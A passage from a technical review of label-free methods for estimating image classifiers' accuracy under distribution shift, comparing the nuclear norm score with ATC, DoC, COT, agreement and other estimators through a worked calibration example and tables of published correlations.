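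Deng and colleagues tested the effect of test-set size by keeping a random 20% to 90% of the images in each ImageNet-C test set. For all three classifiers, R² stayed above 0.960 and ρ above 0.970. But the smallest subsets still had 10,000 of the 50,000 images, or about ten per class, and the table shows almost no effect at that size. The results support the normalisation for large test sets, but the test did not cover sizes near n = k.

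It is safest to draw calibration sets of the same size as the test set, so that any effect of size is the same in both. If n is smaller than k, it is better to decompose P directly, because the Gram matrix has at least k − n eigenvalues that should be exactly zero, and rounding can turn them into small positive numbers. The direct method takes little compute with so few rows.

### Fitting the line

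The score is not itself an accuracy, so developers have to convert it using test sets on which the model's accuracy is known. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure for their own score in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* and note that it works with other measures too. They compute the score and the true accuracy on synthetic test sets, fit a straight line, and use it to estimate accuracy on the unlabelled set from that set's score. They also report the mean absolute error of the estimates, which shows how far off, in percentage points, a user can expect an estimate to be.

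The synthetic sets are usually corrupted copies of labelled source images that the model did not see in training. The copies keep their labels, so one labelled set can yield dozens of calibration sets without further labelling. A full set of 95 corruptions of 50,000 images requires running the network 4.75 million times, but using smaller subsets reduces this computation.

Guillory and colleagues instead fit a line that predicts the drop in accuracy from source to target using the change in average confidence or another measure of the shift. They then subtract the predicted drop from the source accuracy. For one model with a fixed set of classes, the source score and source accuracy are constants, so a line with an intercept gives the same estimate whether it is fitted to the changes or to the target scores and accuracies themselves. The estimates can differ when the test sets contain different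 subsets of the classes, because the source accuracy then has to be recomputed for each subset.

A straight line fitted to raw accuracies can give estimates above 100% or below 0%. Deng and colleagues therefore transform both axes with the probit, which maps a proportion p to the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), have a similar effect and are easier to compute. Both transforms are infinite at 0 and 1, so a set with an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100% needs a small adjustment or has to be left out.

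Developers should also choose corruptions whose scores extend above and below the test set's score, because the relationship may not stay linear outside the fitted range. In Guillory and colleagues' data, synthetic corruptions lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average, and natural shifts such as sketches and new photographs lowered it by 23. Corruptions of varied strength should therefore cover most natural shifts of this kind, but they are unlikely to cover ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because models misclassify them, where accuracy fell by 87 points.

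The variety of the shifts matters as much as their range. The five strengths of one ImageNet-C corruption tend to deviate from the line in the same direction. If blurred images lie above the line, adding more strengths of blur pulls the line towards them without adding much information about other shifts. Deng and colleagues also use six types of corruption, at five strengths each, that take account of the depth of a scene, such as fog that thickens with distance or blur that affects only the background. These resemble real camera effects more closely than a filter applied evenly to the whole picture.

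### Checking the line

For the same reason, leaving out one set at a time is too lenient a check. If the line was fitted to sets with fog at strengths 2 and 4, predicting accuracy on fog at strength 3 is easy. A fairer check is to leave out all strengths of one type of shift, fit the line to the rest, predict the accuracies of the left-out sets, and repeat this for every type. Guillory and colleagues go further by grouping all shifts with known similarities, so that the shifts used for checking differ from the calibration shifts in both style and size.

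Deng and colleagues ran a check of this kind on CIFAR-10. They made 200 test sets by applying three corruptions at random strengths, picked at random from ten that were chosen to look unlike those used for calibration. The sets lay around the line fitted on the standard corruptions, both for the nuclear norm and for the three confidence-based scores they compared with it.

Passing such a check is necessary but not sufficient. Most of the measures that Guillory and colleagues tested, including the Fréchet distance, helped predict accuracy on held-out synthetic corruptions but failed on natural shifts. Average confidence, used directly as the estimate without a fitted line, did better on natural shifts. Deng and colleagues report better results for the nuclear norm, with most natural test sets close to the synthetic line, but that finding comes from particular models and datasets. A developer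 with even one labelled set from a natural shift, such as last year's images from another site, learns more from testing the line on it than from adding another type of blur.

### A worked estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier has ten classes, and its developers have 10,000 labelled source images that they did not use for training. They make five calibration sets, each with a different type of corruption, and compute the score and the accuracy on each.

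| Corruption | Score | Accuracy | Log-odds of score (x) | Log-odds of accuracy (y) | Prediction with this type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.94 | 91% | 2.752 | 2.314 | 90.7% |
| Compression | 0.90 | 83% | 2.197 | 1.586 | 84.2% |
| Fog | 0.85 | 77% | 1.735 | 1.208 | 74.7% |
| Motion blur | 0.79 | 64% | 1.325 | 0.575 | 65.8% |
| Noise | 0.70 | 52% | 0.847 | 0.080 | 51.5% |

The mean of x is 1.771 and the mean of y is 1.153. The slope b is the sum of the products of the deviations from these means, 2.569, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of x, 2.197. This gives b = 1.170 and a = 1.153 − 1.170 × 1.771 = −0.919. The line is

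y = −0.919 + 1.170x,

with an R² of 0.994. The last column of the table comes from refitting the line without the corruption in question. These predictions miss the true accuracies by 1.2 percentage points on average and by 2.3 at most.

The developers now score 10,000 unlabelled images from a new camera and get 0.82. The log-odds of 0.82 are 1.516, so y = −0.919 + 1.170 × 1.516 = 0.855. Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^−0.855) ≈ 0.70, an estimated accuracy of 70%.

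The error range depends on how far the calibration points scatter around the line. Their squared distances from it add up to 0.0173. Dividing by 3, the number of points minus the two fitted coefficients, and taking the square root gives s = 0.076. The usual 95% range for a new point is

y ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m + (x − x̄)²/S_xx),

where m is the number of calibration sets, x̄ is the mean of x, and S_xx is the sum of its squared deviations. For five sets, t is 3.18. The square root is 1.109, so the range is 0.855 ± 0.268, or 0.587 to 1.123. In terms of accuracy, this is 64% to 75%.

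The range is 11 points wide despite an R² of 0.994. More types of corruption would reduce t and the smaller terms under the root, but with the same scatter the range would never be narrower than about 67% to 73%. If the fit includes several strengths of each type, treating each strength as an independent set makes the range too narrow. The errors when whole types are left out of the fit are then a better guide.

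The formula also assumes that the new camera's images deviate from the line no more than the corruptions do. This assumption fails when a model makes confident mistakes, as on ObjectNet, or when the class proportions change sharply, which needs a separate correction. Labelling a random sample of the new images requires no assumption about the shift. If the true accuracy is 70%, about 260 labelled images give a 95% range as wide as the one above. The score is therefore most useful when there are too many test sets to label a few hundred images from each, or when labels are slow or very expensive to get.

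### If the aim is to rank models

Developers can rank several models on one test set by score alone, without a line that converts scores to accuracies, because any increasing conversion would leave the order the same. They have to score every model on the same images and keep the same classes. The size of the test set then matters less, since the normaliser is the same for every model.

Temperature becomes more of a problem because two equally accurate models whose logits differ in scale can get different scores at T = 0.4. Doubling all of a network's logits doesn't change its predicted classes, but it has the same effect on the score as halving the temperature. Fitting a separate temperature for each model on labelled source data would reduce this difference, but developers often lack such data for models they have downloaded.

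With labelled source data, they can instead fit a separate line for each model and rank the estimated accuracies. In the earlier example, where the worse of models A and B always had the higher score, separate lines would choose the better model every time. This requires a full set of calibration runs for every candidate. The ranking is also uncertain when the estimates are close relative to their error ranges. Two models with estimates of 70% and 72% and error ranges of 11 points could easily be in the opposite order.

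## How closely the score follows one model's accuracy across test sets

When one image classifier is tested on many corrupted copies of the same photographs, the nuclear norm of its predictions rises almost linearly with its accuracy. Deng and colleagues found this in 2023 for all 12 models they tested, and for each model the norm's relationship with accuracy was closer to linear than that of four simpler scores. The evidence for natural shifts, such as from photographs to drawings, is weaker and covers far fewer test sets.

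### The four simpler scores

All four come from the same softmax outputs as the nuclear norm. Average confidence is the highest probability in each row of P, averaged over the test images. Average negative entropy is the average entropy of the rows with its sign reversed, so a higher value means more certain predictions. Neither depends on how the predictions across the test set are spread over the classes.

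The other two also use labelled source data. Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed, starts from the classifier's accuracy on the source data and subtracts the drop in average confidence:

DoC = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence).

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, sets a threshold t so that the share of source images with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy on those images. It then estimates test accuracy as the share of test images with confidence above t.

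Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten source images correctly, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. These average 0.846, and eight of them exceed a threshold of 0.70. On ten test images, the confidences are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 70%, and DoC gives 80% − (84.6% − 70%) = 65.4%. ATC gives 50%, because only five test images exceed the threshold.

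For a fixed model, DoC is average confidence plus a constant, so the two scores always put the test sets in the same order, and their values of ρ are identical for all 12 models. Their R² values differ only because Deng and colleagues stretch both axes before fitting the line, and adding a constant before the stretch changes the shape of the relation. The comparison therefore includes three distinct competing orderings, not four.

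### Results for 12 models

Deng and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, three CIFAR-10 classifiers and three CUB-200 bird species classifiers. Three of the ImageNet models (ViT, BEiT and Swin) are transformers, and the other three are convolutional networks. They tested each model on 95 test sets, corrupted in the same way as ImageNet-C. The table gives R² between each score and accuracy.

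| Model | Average confidence | Negative entropy | ATC | DoC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| ViT | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 0.991 |
| BEiT | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Swin | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.815 | 0.791 | 0.949 |
| DenseNet | 0.938 | 0.929 | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.995 |
| ResNet152-BiT | 0.891 | 0.877 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.981 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.894 | 0.866 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.967 |
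| Average | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.979 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| ResNet-20 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.989 |
| RepVGG-A0 | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.992 |
| VGG-11 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| Average | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.908 | 0.990 |
| **CUB-200** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.818 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.987 |
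| PMG | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.977 | 0.903 | 0.990 |
| Average | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.989 |

The nuclear norm has the highest R² in every row and is the most consistent score; its R² never falls below 0.949. Still, the differences between architectures matter in practice. The square root of 1 − R² gives the typical distance from the line as a fraction of the spread of the accuracies. It is 0.07 for DenseNet and 0.23 for Swin, so estimates for Swin would be about three times as far off if both models' accuracies were equally spread out.

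The nuclear norm's lead over ATC, the best rival on average, is 0.003 for BEiT and 0.636 for ResNet-101, with a median of 0.06 over the 12 models. Without ResNet-101, its lead in the CUB-200 averages falls from 0.26 to 0.07.

Much of the nuclear norm's remaining lead comes from its more linear relation to accuracy rather than from a better ordering of the test sets. For RepVGG-A0, ATC ranked the 95 test sets almost as well as the nuclear norm did (ρ = 0.985, against 0.996), but its relation to accuracy was curved, and its R² was only 0.841. Fitting a curve instead of a line would probably make ATC's disadvantage much smaller. For ResNet-101 on the bird photographs, however, ATC also ordered the test sets poorly (ρ = 0.775, against 0.998 for the nuclear norm).

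On CIFAR-10 and CUB-200, the other scores often underestimated accuracy on the hardest test sets, though all the scores did well on the easy ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the nuclear norm's advantage to dispersity, which the confidence-based scores don't measure. Their explanation is consistent with the results for mutual information, which adds a dispersity term to negative entropy and correlated more strongly with accuracy than negative entropy alone.

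All these figures measure how well a fitted line describes the relation between score and accuracy. ATC (Garg et al.) and DoC (Guillory et al.) are designed to estimate accuracy directly, without a line, and R² does not show how large their errors would be when used this way. The table therefore does not show that the nuclear norm is the better choice for a developer who has labelled source data but no time to build dozens of corrupted sets.

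### ProjNorm, ALine-D and random corruptions

In a smaller test, Deng and colleagues compared the nuclear norm with two methods that need more than one set of predictions. ProjNorm, the fine-tuning method from the Dispersion Score comparison, uses the classifier's own predictions as labels for the test images. ALine-D estimates the accuracy of a collection of models from how often they agree. The table gives the results for a ResNet18 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

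| Method | R² | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| ProjNorm | 0.973 | 0.980 |
| ALine-D | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.990 | 0.997 |

The differences are small, and they come from one architecture on one dataset. The stronger argument for the nuclear norm here is that it takes less computation, since it needs neither fine-tuning on every test set nor additional models.

Deng and colleagues also used the 200 randomly corrupted CIFAR-10 sets to test the scores on less orderly data. On the sets with low accuracy, the nuclear norm stayed closer to the fitted line than the confidence-based scores did. But they tested only a ResNet-20 and present the result as a scatter plot, without a correlation or an average error.

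### Few natural test sets behind the line

The reported correlations come entirely from synthetic corruptions. The 95 sets in each collection contain the same images, and therefore the same class proportions, and they represent at most 19 independent kinds of shift.

Deng and colleagues also scored ten natural test sets and compared their positions with the line fitted to the corruptions. Six belong to ImageNet: three versions of ImageNet-V2, a set of sketches, ImageNet-R (renditions), and ObjectNet. Three belong to CIFAR-10, and the last is a set of bird paintings for CUB-200. Five of the ten (the ImageNet-V2 versions, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2) were meant to repeat the original collection process with new images, so they test a mild shift. Only the other five involve a larger change of style or source.

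Most of these sets fall near the line in the plots, which is encouraging because the fit does not guarantee that sketches will follow the same trend as blurred photographs. However, the published evidence is limited to plots with stretched axes. Without a table of errors, readers cannot tell whether a point near the line is off by two percentage points or eight.

The main text of the 2023 paper describes all six ImageNet test sets, including ObjectNet, as very close to the line. It counts this as an advantage over rival scores, which put ObjectNet and the sketches far from it. The appendix, however, describes ObjectNet as "always off the linear line" and attributes this to confident mistakes. ObjectNet could be nearer to the line under the nuclear norm than under the other scores and still be clearly off it, in which case its estimated accuracy would still be wrong. The appendix is the safer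 guide because it reports the deviation as a general observation and gives a plausible cause.

Some of the deviation may also arise because the outputs for ObjectNet cover only 113 classes, while the ImageNet-C sets used to fit the line cover all 1,000.

### Vision-language models and depth-aware corruptions

In 2025, Deng and colleagues extended the comparison to two versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as a sentence containing the class's name, and needs no training on ImageNet's labels. The comparisons give one number per class, and the softmax turns these numbers into a row of P as usual.

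The extension also reports correlations for the depth-aware corruptions (ImageNet-3D), which provide 30 test sets per model. One of the newly compared methods, confidence optimal transport (COT), measures how far the predicted probabilities would have to move to become fully confident predictions spread evenly over the classes. Like the nuclear norm, COT depends on both confidence and dispersity. The table gives R² for the two kinds of corruption.

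| Model | ATC, ImageNet-C | COT, ImageNet-C | Nuclear norm, ImageNet-C | ATC, ImageNet-3D | COT, ImageNet-3D | Nuclear norm, ImageNet-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| DenseNet | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.409 | 0.957 | 0.967 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| CLIP-ViT-B | 0.958 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.976 |
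| CLIP-ConvNeXt | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.975 |

The nuclear norm predicts accuracy about as well for CLIP as for ordinary classifiers, so the relation doesn't require training on ImageNet's labels. But it no longer does best in every comparison. On ImageNet-C, COT did slightly better for both CLIP models, and ATC did better for one of them. On ImageNet-3D, ATC had a higher R² than the nuclear norm for all five models, by at most 0.02.

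ATC's low average on ImageNet-C is almost entirely due to ConvNeXt. Without it, the averages are 0.972 for ATC and 0.985 for the nuclear norm. ATC's ConvNeXt figure is uncertain because the 2023 paper reports an R² of 0.888 for a model of the same name on the same 95 test sets. Between the two papers, the R² for average confidence fell from 0.894 to 0.543, while the nuclear norm's stayed at 0.967. One possible cause is that the softmax temperature changed for the competing methods. The nuclear norm's correlation with accuracy is therefore better established than the size of its lead over those methods.

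CLIP is a vision-language model, but these experiments use it to sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. The results are weak evidence about language models that classify text, where corruptions such as blur have no direct counterpart. They are even weaker evidence about models that generate free-form text, because those models have no prediction matrix with one column per class.

### A comparison by the developers of GdScore

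*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) provides a check from outside Deng's group. It also introduces its own score, GdScore, which gives each test image a provisional label. This label is the predicted class if the model's confidence is above 0.5 and a random class otherwise. GdScore is the size of the gradient of the loss on these labels with respect to the last layer's weights. A larger gradient suggests lower accuracy because the layer would have to change more to fit the test images.

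The table gives the R² between the nuclear norm and accuracy for two standard residual networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and a wider one, WRN-50-2. It also gives the number of test sets used to compute each correlation.

| Test data | Test sets | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | WRN-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 95 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 75 | 0.983 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Entity-13 | up to 95 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
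| Entity-30 | up to 95 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.985 |
| Office-Home | 12 | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.766 |
| Camelyon17 | 3 | 0.858 | 0.849 | 0.983 |

The first four rows confirm the 2023 result on new datasets and networks. Entity-13 and Entity-30 group ImageNet's classes into 13 and 30 broad ones, and the test images show kinds of object that were absent from the training data, which Xie and colleagues classify as subpopulation shift. But the test sets also come from ImageNet-C, so corruptions of graded strength again cause much of the variation in accuracy. Neither dataset has the deliberately misleading cues found in the CelebA task.

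The last two rows involve natural shifts. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. The reported ρ of 1.000 is weak evidence because it rests on only three test sets, which an unrelated score would order correctly one time in six.

Office-Home has four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Xie and colleagues trained a network on each domain and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 pairs of training and test domains per architecture. The reported values of ρ are consistent with 12 points. With so few points, the correlation is imprecise. For ResNet50's R² of 0.731, a rough 95% range is 0.30 to 0.92, even if the points are treated as independent. The three architectures agree closely, but they share the same 12 pairs, so their agreement adds little evidence.

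Unlike the other R² values, each Office-Home value pools 12 points from four networks trained on different images, three per network. If the line relating score to accuracy differs between networks, pooling lowers R² even when each network's points fall exactly on its own line. The drop from about 0.98 to about 0.73 may therefore reflect differences between networks as well as the difficulty of natural shifts.

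Xie and colleagues' formula for the norm could contribute too. It is ||P||_*, without the division by √(min(n, k) × n). Omitting the division doesn't affect R² for corrupted copies of one test set, because they are all the same size. But Office-Home's art domain has about 2,400 images and each of the others about 4,400, so the raw norm for the art images would be about a quarter too low relative to the others. The formula also uses the plain softmax outputs rather than a temperature of 0.4. If the code follows the formula, the Office-Home results understate how closely the score, as Deng and colleagues define it, follows accuracy.

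Comparing several scores on the same data shows more clearly how much of the drop is specific to the nuclear norm. The table gives R² averaged over the three networks. These averages are calculated from the individual results because some of the averages printed in the paper do not match them. For the nuclear norm on Entity-30, the paper prints 0.989, but the three values average 0.981.

| Score | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C | Entity-30 | Office-Home |
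|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.935 | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Negative entropy | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.756 | 0.733 |
| ATC | 0.946 | 0.712 | 0.824 | 0.480 |
| ProjNorm | 0.986 | 0.971 | 0.949 | 0.135 |
| GdScore | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.838 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.730 |

On the corrupted sets, the nuclear norm does much better than the three confidence-based scores and about as well as ProjNorm and GdScore. On Office-Home, it does slightly worse than average confidence, the simplest score in the table. ProjNorm nearly matches the best score on CIFAR-100-C but fails almost completely on Office-Home, so a score's performance on corrupted images is a poor guide to its performance when the image style changes.

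GdScore's lead on Office-Home also calls for some caution, because its developers had reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. GdScore also depends heavily on its confidence threshold. On Office-31, a similar dataset of everyday objects, its R² with a ResNet18 was 0.667 at a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.114 at 0.8. Xie and colleagues use 0.5 for every dataset, arguing that a prediction with a lower probability is more likely wrong than right. This reasoning relies on calibrated probabilities, which are least likely under natural shifts.

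The results under natural shifts are also weaker on PACS and DomainNet, which, like Office-Home, mix photographs with drawings. *MANO*, co-written by Deng and several GdScore authors, reports average R² values for the nuclear norm of 0.609 on PACS and 0.805 on DomainNet.

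## How well the score ranks different architectures on one test set

Estimates differ on how well the nuclear norm ranks different models on a single test set. Its Spearman's ρ with accuracy averages 0.46 over 29 shifted datasets in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, and 0.88 in the 2025 extension by Deng and colleagues. The two groups ranked different collections of models, which probably explains much of the gap.

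### Results on 29 datasets

Yu and colleagues collected 1,444 trained models for their benchmark, ODP-Bench, and tested ten label-free estimators on them. For each dataset, they computed ρ between an estimator's scores and the true accuracies of a pool of models. The ImageNet pool has 109 ready-made models from torchvision, and the CIFAR-10 pool has 57 (19 architectures, each trained three times). For PACS, Office-Home and four similar collections, each comparison covers 30 models but only two architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so these six collections are weaker evidence of how well an estimator ranks models across architectures.

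The table gives ρ for the nuclear norm, the Dispersion Score and ATC, the thresholded confidence score.

| Dataset | What changes | Nuclear norm | Dispersion Score | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.934 | 0.903 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Corruption | 0.829 | 0.718 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.933 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.553 | 0.274 | 0.617 |
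| PACS | Style | 0.769 | 0.772 | 0.708 |
| Office-Home | Style | 0.594 | 0.541 | 0.911 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.841 |
| ImageNet sketches | Style | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet-R | Style | 0.325 | 0.232 | 0.742 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.970 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.449 | 0.475 | 0.219 |
| ObjectNet | Camera position | 0.674 | 0.689 | 0.794 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera position | 0.440 | 0.438 | 0.370 |
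| iWildCam (wildlife) | Camera position | 0.103 | 0.273 | 0.669 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time and region | 0.716 | 0.678 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet-Vid (video frames) | Time | 0.712 | 0.648 | −0.095 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Experimental batch | 0.882 | 0.863 | 0.983 |
| Camelyon17 | Data collection | 0.632 | 0.747 | 0.296 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Data collection | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Data collection | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.780 |
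| STL-10 | Data collection | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.718 |
| CINIC-10 | Data collection | 0.318 | 0.307 | 0.706 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Data collection | 0.260 | 0.323 | 0.993 |
| Amazon (reviews) | Data collection | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.749 |
| VLCS | Data collection | −0.036 | 0.145 | 0.472 |
| CelebA | Demographics | 0.498 | 0.602 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | Demographics | 0.327 | 0.782 | 0.052 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Demographics | −0.779 | −0.850 | 0.806 |
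| ImageNet-A | Deliberately hard images | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.503 |

Yu and colleagues call an estimator effective on a dataset if ρ exceeds 0.7. The nuclear norm is effective on 7 of the 29 datasets. ATC is effective on 19 and has an average ρ of 0.68.

The nuclear norm does best on the four corruption datasets, where ρ averages 0.73, compared with 0.42 on the other datasets. To save computation, Yu and colleagues used only the strongest level of each corruption in ImageNet-C, which makes it a harder test than one on all five levels.

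Severe shift cannot be the main reason for the low values elsewhere, because ρ is only 0.260 on ImageNet-V2, one of the mildest shifts in the table. ATC ranks the same models on the same images almost perfectly, so the low ρ on ImageNet-V2 must come mostly from comparing the nuclear norms of different models.

Accuracy can also be easy to predict under a natural shift. On NICO++, whose domains differ in background, such as grass, rock or water, nine of the ten estimators score above 0.7. Yu and colleagues suggest that these backgrounds change the inputs much more than the relation between input and label. That is close to covariate shift, which the nuclear norm's proponents assume.

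The results on the two text datasets do not support using the score on text classifiers. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, choosing the model with the highest nuclear norm would usually select one of the worse ones. One possible cause is that most comments are not toxic, so a model that splits them more evenly between the two classes gets a higher score without being more accurate.

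The Dispersion Score does about as well as the nuclear norm overall, with an average ρ of 0.47 and a ρ above 0.7 on seven datasets. The two scores' ρ values are within 0.1 of each other on 22 of the 29 datasets. The largest difference is on CheXpert, where the Dispersion Score reaches 0.782 and the nuclear norm 0.327. For a fixed model, the Dispersion Score's average ρ was about 0.99, so varying the architecture lowers its ρ as much as it lowers the nuclear norm's.

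### Agreement, neighbourhood invariance and optimal transport

Three other estimators did better than the nuclear norm on average, besides ATC. All of them need more than a single set of predictions.

The first uses agreement between models. Two models agree on an image if they predict the same class, so measuring agreement requires no labels. In 2021 Miller and colleagues reported that, for many collections of models, accuracy on shifted data is close to a linear function of source accuracy after a probit transform. In 2022 Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of models tends to follow the same line. Developers can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate shifted accuracy from source accuracy.

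Suppose the fitted line is y = 0.8x − 0.49, and a model has a source accuracy of 80%. The probit of 0.80 is 0.842, so y = 0.18, or an accuracy of 57% on the shifted data. This version applies the same line to every model, so it ranks them exactly as source accuracy does if the line slopes upward. The variant ALine-D also uses each model's agreement rates on the shifted data, which can change the order.

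Agreement has a ρ above 0.7 on 20 datasets, the most of any score in the benchmark, and reaches 0.996 on ImageNet-V2. It fails when models agree on wrong answers. Its ρ is 0.197 on ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because they were misclassified, and −0.637 on Camelyon17.

According to a related theory, two models disagree as often as they err if their combined predictions are calibrated for each class. Yu and colleagues found much larger calibration errors on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, but agreement still ranked models better on RxRx1 (0.979 against 0.926). Its success therefore does not seem to depend on calibration.

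Neighbourhood invariance makes several altered copies of each test image and measures how often the model gives them the same class. It needs no labels or source data, but the developer has to choose alterations that preserve the true class. Its ρ is 0.818 on ImageNet-A, where no other estimator exceeds 0.7, and 0.859 on ImageNet-R. It is negative on RxRx1 (−0.538), Camelyon17 (−0.513) and CheXpert (−0.786), perhaps because alterations that suit ordinary photographs do not suit medical and cell images. Yu and colleagues did not run it on text, which has no obvious counterpart to small image changes.

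Confidence optimal transport (COT) assigns a class to every test image so that the class proportions match those of the source data. It chooses the assignment that minimizes the average of 1 − p_j, where p_j is the model's probability for the class j assigned to an image, and uses this minimum as the estimated error.

For example, a model gives class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on four images, and the source data contain equal numbers of A and B. The model predicts A every time, with an average confidence of 0.75. COT has to assign two images to B, and it chooses the last two because they have the highest probabilities of B. The probabilities of the assigned classes are then 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.6, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. If the predicted classes match the source proportions, COT gives the same estimate as average confidence.

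COTT, the variant with a threshold, applies ATC's method to costs instead of confidence. It sets a threshold for each model so that the share of labelled source images with higher costs equals the model's source error. The estimated error is the share of test images with costs above that threshold. Both versions assume that class proportions barely change, and both fail badly on the three subpopulation datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert).

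The next table summarises all ten estimators. Its averages and counts are calculated from the published values of ρ. MDE, the energy-based score by Peng and colleagues, depends on the size of the logits.

| Estimator | Needs besides model and test inputs | Average ρ | Datasets above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Labelled source data | 0.68 | 19 |
| Agreement | Labelled source data, other models | 0.67 | 20 |
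| COTT | Labelled source data | 0.59 | 18 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Suitable alterations | 0.51 | 15 of 27 |
| Dispersion Score | Access to features | 0.47 | 7 |
| Nuclear norm | Nothing | 0.46 | 7 |
| COT | Source class proportions | 0.36 | 7 |
| *MANO* score | Nothing | 0.34 | 4 |
| DoC | Source data | 0.26 | 5 |
| MDE | Nothing | −0.34 | 0 |

Without the three subpopulation datasets, COTT has the highest average, at 0.76, and the nuclear norm's average stays at 0.46. MDE's ρ is negative on 23 datasets, so reversing its sign would make its average match the *MANO* score's.

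DoC may do poorly partly because Yu and colleagues define it as the change in average confidence, without adding source accuracy. Source accuracy differs between models, so leaving it out can change the models' ranking.

### Why each model can have its own line

A score can follow each model's accuracy closely and still rank the models badly, as with the invented models A and B in the first section. The size of the ranking error depends on how far apart the models' lines are relative to the variation in their scores.

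Let x be the log-odds of the score and y the log-odds of accuracy, and suppose each model follows y = a + bx. The slope b is the same for all models, but the intercept a differs. For one model on many test sets, a is constant and the correlation is perfect. For many models on one test set, let s_x be the standard deviation of their scores and s_a that of their intercepts. If the two are unrelated, the correlation between score and accuracy is

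r = b s_x / √(b² s_x² + s_a²).

With b = 1 and s_a = 0.3, the correlation depends on s_x as follows.

| Spread of scores, s_x | Correlation r |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |

Differences between intercepts that hardly affect a ranking of very unequal models can therefore ruin a ranking of similar ones. If models with higher intercepts also tend to have lower scores, r is even lower and can become negative.

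Intercepts can differ because models differ in calibration. Of two models that are 80% accurate, one may give its predicted classes an average probability of 0.95 and the other 0.75. When predictions are balanced across classes and confidence is the same on every image, the nuclear norm score equals that confidence, so the first model scores much higher at the same accuracy.

The benchmark has fairly direct evidence for this explanation. COT and COTT use the same transport costs, and COTT only adds a threshold for each model. Adding the threshold raises ρ from 0.357 to 0.986 on ImageNet-V2, from 0.582 to 0.987 on the sketches, and from 0.404 to 0.885 on ImageNet-R. But the threshold also depends on each model's source accuracy, so part of the gain may come from that information rather than from correcting calibration.

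The four best estimators all avoid comparing raw confidence between models. ATC and COTT use labelled source data to adjust for each model, while agreement and neighbourhood invariance use only predicted classes, which do not depend on the scale of the logits.

Results on four test sets for CIFAR-10 models also fit this explanation. Four scores with very different formulas have almost the same ρ.

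| Test set | Nuclear norm | *MANO* score | Dispersion Score | MDE with its sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.508 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.318 | 0.320 | 0.307 | 0.301 |
| STL-10 | 0.432 | 0.412 | 0.419 | 0.402 |

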